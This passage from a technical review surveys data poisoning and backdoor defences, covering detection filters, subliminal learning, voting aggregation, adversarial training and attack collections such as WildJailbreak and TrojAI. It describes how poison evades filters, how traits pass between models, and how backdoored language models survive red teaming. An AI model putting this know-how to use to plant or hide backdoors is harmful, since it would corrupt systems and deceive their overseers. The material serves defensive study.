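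Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked. One attacker changed both pictures and wording, which hid 99% of the poison but cut the attack's success rate from 87.4% to 8.1% even without a filter. This supports the idea that hiding poison makes it less effective. Another attacker used two alternative phrasings, and TraceGuard found only 12.7% of the poison. After filtering, the attack succeeded 16.5% of the time, up from 1.6%.

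A more serious weakness is that TraceGuard missed the poison in one attack at all four tested shares below 5%. It also removed 5–10% of the data from poison-free single-source collections and 20% from a poison-free mixed-source one, so a curator cannot treat a removal as evidence of an attack.

### Crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than web crawls, which should make poison easier to find. In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea tested this on a set of mathematics questions in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*. Their attacker wanted the fine-tuned model to reveal other contributors' questions. Some of the poisoned examples paired a request for a question on a topic, such as matrices, with a suitable question. With 50 poisoned examples, a 14-billion-parameter model reproduced 8.8% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, up from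 2.4% without poison.

The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors, which look for unusual text. They ran each detector on the instructions, on the responses and on both together. They also had a language model judge whether each example was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy. Five of these ten setups found none of the poisoned examples.

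| Setup | Poison found | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| CVDD detector, responses | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| CVDD detector, instructions and responses | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DATE detector, instructions | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK detector, responses | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Language model as judge | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| The other five setups | 0% | 0% |

About 2% of the examples were poisoned, so the alarms in the third, fourth and fifth rows were no more accurate than random guesses. Even the best setup would have left about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples in place, and 50 were enough for the attack to work.

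The poison was hard to find because a request for a question about matrices, followed by such a question, is ordinary text in a mathematics dataset. The judge also had no grounds to reject any single exchange, since the harm comes from training the model on many of them. Furukawa and Oprea did not test spectral signatures or activation clustering, which examine how a trained model represents the examples. A curator who knew the attack could also search for requests with the same wording.

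### Subliminal learning

Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers could pass on a habit of answering in German without containing any German. Cloud and colleagues described this kind of transfer, called subliminal learning, in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the lists in their main experiment came from a "teacher" model instructed to be obsessed with cats, and a "student" model fine-tuned on them sometimes came to prefer cats too. The effect was strongest when the teacher and student started as copies of the same model.

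Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose both models start with parameters θ₀, and one small training step towards the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output at θ₀. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

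step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. The input affects J, and so the size of the result, but not its sign. The teacher moved to reduce its loss on the trait, so the student's step also reduces that loss or, at worst, leaves it unchanged. The argument fails if the student starts elsewhere, because its J would be different and the gap between the two models would not be just Δ. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed derivation along these lines.

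The theorem covers a single step, whereas real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested a longer run on a small network with one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs. The researchers trained a teacher to read digits, then trained a student with the same starting parameters only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Afterwards, the student read real digits with 55% accuracy on average, despite never having trained on any. When the researchers removed the part of each step that also improved digit reading, accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing, but the student still copied the spare outputs as well as before.

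Poison can spread in the same way. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a teacher model on pictures of trousers and sandals with the labels swapped, then trained student models to copy only its answers about digits. A student with a small, simple network made the trouser-and-sandal mistake about 41% as often as the teacher. Two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, picked up almost nothing, so the risk depends heavily on the kind of network.

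Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting parameters. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that sharing them makes a large difference but is not necessary. Using small Pythia models, they counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students did, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their pretraining data, 19% did, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

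The type of fine-tuning may matter too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no effect in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters when training changed all their parameters. The effect appeared only with a method that trains a small set of added parameters. Tang and colleagues did see the effect when training changed every parameter, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

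Their study also suggests why filters struggle with such data. They replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones, drawn in proportion to how often the teacher had begun a list with each. These random lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Much of the signal can therefore lie in the overall frequencies of the numbers, so there may be no distinct group of bad examples to delete. Draganov and colleagues found in February 2026 that their fine-tuning poison, Phantom Transfer, survived all eleven data-level defences they tested, including activation clustering and spectral signatures.

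### Outvoting the poison

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate slices and trains one model on each, without trying to find the poisoned examples. All k models then vote on each question, and the most common answer wins.

A hash of each example alone determines its slice, so adding or deleting one example doesn't move the others. One inserted example can therefore affect only one slice, one model and one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes.

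Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture, with 620 votes for "stop sign", 300 for "speed limit" and 80 for other answers. The lead is 320 votes, so changing 160 votes would produce a tie at 460 each. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the answer with the lower number in a fixed list. If "stop sign" has the lower number, it wins the tie, and 160 inserted examples cannot change the result. If "speed limit" has the lower number, the guarantee covers only 159. The general formula is

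guaranteed number = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two answers, the guarantee is the lowest number this formula gives for any rival.

Deleting an example counts as one change, as inserting one does, but altering an example counts as two because the altered version may land in a different slice. The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, even if the attacker knows the hash and aims each example at a different slice. It is also useful to a developer whose data may already contain poison. If the vote is 620 to 300 and the data contain no more than 159 inserted examples, the models would have given the same answer without them, though that answer could still be wrong.

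The guarantee also applies to backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided the trigger would not fool unpoisoned models. The same paper describes a variant called bagging, in which each model trains on a random sample of the data. Samples can overlap, so one poisoned example may reach several models, and the guarantee is only probabilistic. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the original method.

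### What the guarantee costs

More slices allow a larger guarantee, but each model then learns from fewer examples. The last column of the table gives the number of inserted or deleted images at which half of the test images still had a correct and guaranteed answer.

| Dataset | Slices | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 images |
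| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 images |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 images |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 images |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 images |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 images |

A model can learn something useful about digits from a few dozen examples, but CIFAR-10 photographs are harder. Even with 50 slices, accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the roughly 93% that Tran and colleagues' ordinary network reached when trained on the whole dataset. The 50 slices gave half of the test images a guarantee against nine poisoned training images out of 50,000, but the backdoors in Tran and colleagues' experiments used at least 250.

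The defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn general features from all the unlabelled pictures, and only the labels need to be split into slices. With 1,000 slices of CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy was 89.0%, and half of the test images had a guarantee against 392 changed labels. But the developer must be able to trust the pictures, because this version does not protect against an attacker who replaces them.

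### Why voting is hard to use with language models

A large language model needs far more data than one slice would contain. If Souly and colleagues had split the data for their 13-billion-parameter model into 1,000 slices, each slice would have suited a model with only 13 million parameters. A thousand such models could not replace the original, because voting would not help with tasks that none of them can do. The developer could train a larger model on each slice, but would then have to run all thousand models for every answer.

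Free text is also hard to vote on. Two models can give the same advice in different words, so there may be no majority even when they agree. The models could instead vote on each token in turn, but every token would need its own guarantee, and an attacker might have to change only one, such as a "not" in medical advice.

Ten slices would be more practical, but the guarantee can never exceed half the number of slices, so it would cover at most five poisoned documents. The real protection might be greater, because the guarantee assumes that a single poisoned document is enough to control a model. If a backdoor needed about 250 documents in each slice, an attacker would have to place about 1,500 to control six of the ten models. This is an extrapolation from experiments on single models, and an attacker may still be able to place 1,500 documents.

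Voting is better suited to systems with a few fixed answers, such as malware detectors. A company with a million labelled apps could train 1,000 detectors on about 1,000 apps each. If they voted 900 to 100 that a program was malware, an attacker would have had to insert at least 400 apps to change that result. The company would first have to check that detectors trained on so few apps were accurate enough.

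## Training on adversarial examples as a defence against poisoning

A developer who cannot find the poisoned data can change the training so that the poison does less harm. Adversarial training is the best-studied way to do this. Researchers developed it to protect trained models against adversarial examples, but it might also work against poisoning, because many poisoned images, like adversarial examples, are only slightly altered.

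### The formula and the bound

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training instead minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max L(x′, yᵢ, θ), with each maximum taken over all x′ such that ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r

Here xᵢ is one of n training images, yᵢ is its label and x′ is any version of the image within distance r. The distance is usually the largest change to any pixel value, and r is often 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. At each training step, the software follows the gradient of the loss uphill to search for the version of each image that the model gets most wrong. It then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on that version. It repeats the search at the next step because the update changes which versions the model gets most wrong.

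Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that this procedure also limits the damage from one kind of poisoning. Suppose an attacker moves each clean image xᵢ by at most r, producing x̃ᵢ, and leaves its label alone. The clean image is then within r of the poisoned one, so it is among the versions that the search covers. Its loss cannot be higher than the worst loss in that range:

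L(xᵢ, yᵢ, θ) ≤ max L(x′, yᵢ, θ), taken over all x′ such that ‖x′ − x̃ᵢ‖ ≤ r

Averaged over all images, the loss on the clean data is therefore at most the adversarial loss on the poisoned data. The developer can reduce this adversarial loss without seeing the clean images or knowing how the attacker chose the changes.

The argument fails when the attacker has changed an image's label. The worst-case loss around that image is then measured against the wrong label, so reducing it trains the model to give that label to the image and everything near it.

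Inserted examples weaken the bound less. If an attacker adds m examples to n clean ones, the clean loss is at most (1 + m/n) times the adversarial loss on the whole set, because losses cannot be negative. If m/n is 1%, the bound is only 1% higher for a given adversarial loss. However, the bound covers only the model's average performance on clean data, which a good backdoor leaves unchanged, and not its behaviour when the trigger is present.

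Many triggers also change pixels by more than r. A sticker that turns a black pixel white changes it by 255, about 32 times the usual r. Raising r to 255 would let the search replace any image with any other, and no model could learn from the resulting images.

The method also assumes that every version within r should have the same label. This is reasonable for a photograph with slightly altered pixels, but replacing one word in a sentence can reverse its meaning, so text has no obvious equivalent of r.

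### When the attacker alters every image

The bound is most relevant to an attacker who slightly alters a whole dataset to make it useless for training. Tao and colleagues tested six such attacks on CIFAR-10, which changed pixel values by up to 8. Networks trained normally on the altered images scored between 9% and 61% on clean test images, compared with 95% for clean training data. Adversarial training raised these scores to between 83% and 87%. Training with random alterations instead of worst-case ones helped much less, with scores between 11% and 63%.

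One of the most damaging attacks gave each of the ten classes its own random pattern and added it to every image in that class. The attack took about six seconds to prepare and reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 10%, the level expected from guessing. The network had apparently learned to recognise the patterns rather than the pictures.

The developer also has to choose the right kind of alteration. Tao and colleagues used a dataset in which each image was a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, and either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. An ordinary network relied on the digit and scored 49% when the digits were random. In earlier work, adversarial training with small changes to the whole image raised this only to 52%. Training with large changes to the digit and none to the photograph raised it to 91%. However, a developer facing unknown poison would not know which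 part of the image is misleading.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) made a stronger poison from adversarial examples. They altered each CIFAR-10 image until a network trained on clean data misclassified it, but kept the original label. A picture of a dog might have faint features that networks associate with cats, but still be labelled "dog". A new network trained on these pictures learned to associate cat features with dogs, and its accuracy on clean images was about 7%, worse than guessing.

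Adversarial training raised accuracy to 83.0%, well below the 94.6% of an ordinary network trained on clean data. None of the six other defences tested got above 25%. Most of the gap from the clean-data network probably comes from adversarial training itself, since Tao and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored only 85% when trained on clean data. The loss of accuracy can be much larger on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite published figures in which adversarial training on clean data lowered the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image network, from 76.13% to 47.91%. They expected poison to lower it further.

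This loss of accuracy is hard to justify if the attacker controls only part of the data. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, ordinary training on the mixture gave 85.3% accuracy, more than adversarial training had reached on the fully poisoned set. When 80% were clean, ordinary training gave 93.7%, almost the same as training on the clean images alone. If 0.1% of a web crawl were poisoned to reduce general accuracy, the defence would therefore reduce it far more than this kind of poison would.

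### Poison designed for adversarial training

Altering every image in a dataset is easiest for an attacker who owns it. A company might alter its pictures before releasing them so that competitors cannot train on them. Researchers call such pictures "unlearnable examples", and since 2021 they have designed several kinds to withstand adversarial training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) described an early one.

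*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that weakens a model's resistance to adversarial examples without reducing its accuracy on clean images. The poison strengthens fragile features, which help to predict the label but disappear after a slight change to the image. With pixel changes and r both set at 8, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, while accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 47.0% to 35.4%. A developer who checked only accuracy on clean images would have thought that the data had improved.

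Doubling r is enough to restore the guarantee. An adversarial example can be up to r from a clean image, which can be up to r from its poisoned version, so the total distance is at most 2r. In practice, setting r to 14 raised accuracy on adversarial examples to 48.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 80.0%.

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a poison that reduces even ordinary accuracy by making the features of different classes overlap. With pixel changes no larger than r, it lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31%, as much as discarding 83% of the training data. This is consistent with the bound, which guarantees only that the clean loss is no higher than the adversarial loss, so the clean loss can be high if the poison keeps the adversarial loss high.

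More recent poisons work across a wider range of training settings. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) found that Wen and colleagues' poison works only when r is large, while two other methods work only when r is less than half the size of the poison's changes. The paper's own method matched or beat the others at every r tested, and also worked against ordinary training. Against the poison in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adversarial training reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the original images. The 2021 results therefore overstate how well adversarial training works against an attacker who has prepared for it.

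### Mixing and cutting up images

An attacker who wants a targeted error or a backdoor usually alters only a small part of the data. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested whether random changes to the training images would disrupt such attacks. They used several methods that developers already used to improve accuracy:

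- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas.
- Cutout blanks out a rectangle.
- MaxUp makes several altered versions of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which makes it a crude form of adversarial training.

In the backdoor test, every training image of one CIFAR-10 class had a small patch added to it. The attack worked 100% of the time with ordinary training and with mixup, but only 36% of the time with CutMix, which often cuts up or covers the patch. CutMix also raised accuracy on clean images from 85% to 94%, because the network could no longer rely on the patch to recognise that class. When only 10% of the class had the patch, CutMix reduced the attack's success rate from 57% to 23%.

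Borgnia and colleagues also tested gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, with 1% of the training images altered. They compared an attacker unaware of the defence with one who designed the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation.

| Augmentation | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, prepared attacker | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic flips and crops | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
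| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Mixup and CutMix barely reduced accuracy, but a prepared attacker still succeeded most of the time. MaxUp was much more effective but lowered accuracy by six percentage points. Each success rate comes from only 20 runs, so small differences between the methods are unreliable.

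### Making poison during training

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, replaced the random changes with an actual poisoning attack on each batch of training data:

1. Split the batch at random, using about three quarters of the images as stand-in poison and the rest as stand-in targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Slightly alter the stand-in poison so that training on it would push the model towards that wrong label. Five steps of gradient matching are enough.
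4. Train the model on the altered images and the targets together, all with their original labels.

The model thus learns to give the right answer for the targets even when the training data contains poison aimed at them. The developer does not need to know the real target, find the real poison or have any data known to be clean.

This reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0%, even though the attacker knew about the defence. There were again only 20 trials, and an attack that succeeds 14% of the time would fail all 20 about 5% of the time. Training against gradient matching also protected against attacks not used in training. MetaPoison's success rate fell from 69.5% to 10%, and the Poison Frogs attack's fell from 100% to 0%.

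Geiping and colleagues compared several defences in a test that retrained only a network's last layer. Their method lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.6%, whereas ordinary adversarial training with an r of 8 lowered it to 77.8%. Both took about 40 minutes, compared with eight for undefended training. But spectral signatures and activation clustering stopped the attack completely in this test, with almost no loss of accuracy or extra time. The researchers had helped these filters by supplying the number of poisoned images and choosing a setting that suited them. When the network was trained from scratch, the researchers' method protected it much better than the filters did.

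Backdoor triggers were harder to train against. Geiping and colleagues put one of two small patches on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and tried several kinds of patch in the defensive training. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after that training.

| Practice patches | Trigger: noisy checkerboard | Trigger: Firefox logo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
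| Patches computed to do the most harm | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Pieces of other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training on noise helped much more against the noisy trigger than against the logo. Computing the most harmful patches took six hours and achieved little, probably because they are hard to find. Training with pieces of other images, which is the same as CutMix, worked best against both triggers and added no training time.

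### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu found that adversarial training can make some backdoors easier to plant. They put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all from one class, and left the labels correct. They measured how often the sticker made a network assign other images to that class.

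| Dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

When the labels are correct, a network can learn the class from the pictures and has little need of the sticker. An ordinary network does this partly by using fragile features. Adversarial training makes those features useless, because the search can erase them within distance r, so the network needs other clues. The sticker is one such clue, because it always appears with the same label and is too conspicuous for small pixel changes to erase. Weng and colleagues supported this explanation with maps of the pixels that mattered to each network. It may be incomplete, however,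 because adversarial training also strengthened a fainter trigger that only removed the blue from a small area.

The NeurIPS review summary of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) suggested more narrowly that robust models more readily learn triggers that are consistent with the correct class. This would be compatible with the opposite result in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), where adversarial training reduced backdoor success from about 100% to between 0% and 5%. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the adversarially trained network misclassified 7% of its training examples, compared with 2% without poisoning. The difference matches the poisoned share, which suggests that the network had not learned the attacker's labels.

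*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the effect also depends on the size and type of the changes used in training. With a checkerboard patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, larger pixel changes in training at first strengthened the backdoor, as Weng and colleagues had found. At an r of 12, the backdoor worked every time. At 16 it almost never worked, but accuracy had fallen to about 70%.

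Shifting pixels was much more effective against the patch, probably because it distorts the patch's shape. It reduced the attack's success rate to 3.0%, with an accuracy of 84.2%. Random shifts that lowered accuracy by about as much left the success rate at 45.0%, so searching for the worst shifts helped. Changing pixel values worked well against a faint picture blended over the whole image, but shifting pixels did not.

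Developers do not know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined the two. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from about 76% to 56%, and one of the blended triggers still worked 22.9% of the time.

Later reviews report mixed results. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists five studies of the trade-off and reports that they generally found models more vulnerable to backdoors after some kinds of adversarial training. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that spatial and combined methods can suppress certain triggers. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label or stealthy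 backdoors.

Targeted attacks can also be adapted to adversarial training. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a clean-label attack that alters a small fraction of the training data to control an adversarially trained model's answer on one chosen input.

### Language models

For language models, adversarial training often means red teaming. People or programs search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developer trains the model to respond properly to them. The search is not limited to a fixed distance r, so the bound for images does not apply.

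The best-known test of adversarial training against backdoors is a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that adversarial training and other safety training had little or no effect on the backdoors. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) concludes that red teaming hid the backdoored behaviour without removing it.

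This can happen when the red team never finds the trigger, because the new training data do not contradict the backdoor. The data may even sharpen it, as clean examples did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) instead proposes removing unknown backdoors from language models by using a dummy backdoor that shares internal mechanisms with them.

### What this means for a repository

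Storing adversarial examples in a repository carries a risk because correctly labelled adversarial examples can act as poison, as Fowl and colleagues showed. Such images did almost no harm when mixed with enough clean ones, so curators who add them should keep the clean originals and record which images they altered.

Stored examples also cannot adapt to the model being trained. Fowl and colleagues note that a model trained on fixed examples only has to fit those particular images, whereas adversarial training makes it answer correctly throughout the area around each image. A repository could instead store clean images with the code and settings for altering them, so each developer can generate new examples during training.

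The best method depends on the attack. CutMix is a sensible default for image classifiers because it weakens patch triggers with almost no loss of accuracy or extra training time. Geiping and colleagues' method protects better against targeted errors, but it lowers accuracy by a few points and makes training take about five times as long. Ordinary adversarial training makes sense against poisoning mainly when someone may have slightly altered most of the dataset.

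Developers who need adversarial training to protect a finished model from adversarial examples should also check that model for backdoors. Weng and colleagues tested two filters that found all the poison in an ordinary ImageNet network but only about half in an adversarially trained one. A method that reconstructs likely triggers from the finished model and trains the model to ignore them worked better. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of a complex watermark trigger to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network, compared with 39.3% in an ordinary one. Both comparisons are imperfect because the attacks on the ordinary networks used false labels, while those on the adversarially trained networks used correct ones.

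## Collections of known attacks for training and testing

Some repositories store attacks on purpose. Developers use them to teach a model the right response, to train a detector, or to test a defence. Each use needs different data. To learn to refuse harmful requests, a model needs examples of them paired with refusals. A detector needs harmless cases as well as attacks. A test means little if the developer used the same cases to build the defence.

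### Teaching a model to refuse

WildJailbreak is a public collection of about 262,000 prompts and responses for training language models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced the collection. The researchers took nearly 17,000 jailbreaks from two public logs of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4 to identify the tricks in them, such as passing off the request as a joke, and grouped the tricks into about 5,700 tactics. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics each.

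The collection has four parts: 50,050 plain harmful prompts, 82,728 disguised harmful ones, 50,050 plain harmless ones and 78,706 disguised harmless ones. The harmless prompts only look dangerous. The researchers labelled each prompt according to what they had instructed a language model to write, so a prompt may be mislabelled if the model did not follow those instructions correctly. Filters removed rewritten attacks that had gone off topic or lost their harmful intent.

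The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 300,000 general examples, with and without 200,000 more from WildJailbreak. They tested each version on disguised prompts kept out of training and on a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks.

| Safety data added | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Separately collected jailbreaks that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused |
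|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain prompts only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

When trained only on harmful prompts, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled attacks. Adding harmless prompts to the training data corrected this and also made the model more resistant to the separately collected jailbreaks.

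These results concern jailbreaks, and *WildTeaming at Scale* leaves the study of backdoors to future research. A refusal dataset may weaken a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but it would probably do little against one that inserts faults into code. The tactics date from 2024 or earlier, so the collection needs new material to stay current.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

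Examples of bad behaviour can be useful even without a corrected response. In inoculation prompting, a developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then omits that instruction when the model is in use. Daniel Tan and colleagues, who described the method in October 2025, fine-tuned a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model that it always spoke Spanish, the finished model answered in capitals, but in English.

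The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. In a simple model with one possible unwanted response, each example raises the model's score for that response in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

Tan and colleagues also found that the method weakened backdoors planted through fine-tuning data. However, a developer has to know roughly what the unwanted behaviour is to write the instruction, so the method suits data with a known fault better than data that might contain an unknown backdoor. The model may also still misbehave when a user asks it to.

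### Training detectors on poisoned models

TrojAI was a programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, to detect backdoors in finished models. Detectors of this kind learn from examples of whole models, so the programme's collection consists of models instead of training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), reports 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. They range from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. The evaluators trained the models themselves, so they knew which ones they had poisoned.

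The programme started in 2020 and ran in dated rounds, which gradually added new tasks, triggers and types of model. In the first round, research teams received 1,000 models for building their detectors, and the evaluators kept back 100 for testing and another 100 as a final check. The teams sent their software to NIST, which ran it on the hidden models without internet access, so the teams could not inspect the test models by hand or adjust a detector while it ran.

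Reese and colleagues measure success by the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most successful detectors worked backwards from a model to reconstruct its trigger. They scored up to 0.91 in the first round, 0.96 in a 2022 round on object detection and 1.00 in a 2024 round on language models, though that last round had only 12 test models. The three rounds on large language models accounted for 1% of the programme's models but a quarter of its storage, which helps explain why their test sets were so small.

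Some clean models also caused false alarms for poisoning because they had learned accidental shortcuts. If every cow in the training images stands on grass, a network may use grass to identify cows, much as a backdoored network responds to its trigger. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts too.

The collection was also useful for repairing models. The evaluators scored repairs by what they called fidelity:

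fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

A repair's fidelity is the fraction of the backdoor's success it removes multiplied by the fraction of the model's accuracy it keeps. A repair that cuts a backdoor's success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76% has a fidelity of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The research institute SRI trained a repair system on 288 image classifiers from a 2022 round, half of them poisoned. The system corrects a network's internal activity when an input appears to contain a trigger. On models from a 2024 round, it reached a fidelity of at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for removing some of the network's weights.

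### Testing on malware that first escaped detection

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection for building and testing malware detectors. It contains 3,238,315 files first submitted to VirusTotal over 64 weeks in 2023 and 2024. Files from the first 52 weeks form the training set and files from the last 12 form the test set, so a detector has to recognise files newer than those it learned from.

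Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days for antivirus companies to update their products before labelling a file. They called it malicious if at least five products without known business or data-sharing links to each other flagged it, and harmless if none did. They discarded the rest. Malware that every product still missed after the wait would be labelled harmless.

A separate challenge set contains 6,315 malicious files that no product flagged at first. The researchers trained a standard detector on the training set and tested it on three groups of malware, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless files. They scored how well it balanced catching malware with avoiding false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score.

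| Malware tested | Malicious files | Share of all files tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.572 |

This score tends to fall when malware is rarer, so part of the drop from the ordinary test set comes from the lower share of malware in the mixture. The chance that the detector rated a random harmless file more suspicious than a random malicious one does not depend on that share, and it was 0.3% for the ordinary test set and 4.6% for the challenge set. The detector also scored much lower on the challenge set than on the new families, even though malware was more common in the challenge mixture. Malware that has already escaped other detectors therefore seems to be a harder test than malware from an unfamiliar family.

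The researchers expect the collection to go out of date and have published the code for building a new one. The two earlier versions cover files from 2017 and 2018, so anyone relying on the official releases would have gone years without new files.

### New attacks and overfitting

The most obvious weakness of these collections is that they contain only attacks somebody has already found or invented. But new attacks often resemble old ones. Training on WildJailbreak cut the success rate of separately collected jailbreaks from 66.0% to 14.0%. After the same training, attacks made in the same way as the training data succeeded only 1.7% of the time. Some of the separately collected jailbreaks may also have used tactics that appeared in the chat logs.

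A detector can also learn the peculiarities of a collection instead of the general signs of an attack. In TrojAI's February 2021 round, one team's early detectors did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next version did worse on the training models but met the round's target on the hidden ones. Another team's detector from December 2020 worked on that round's models but did poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Some later detectors worked across more rounds, so a varied collection probably helps.

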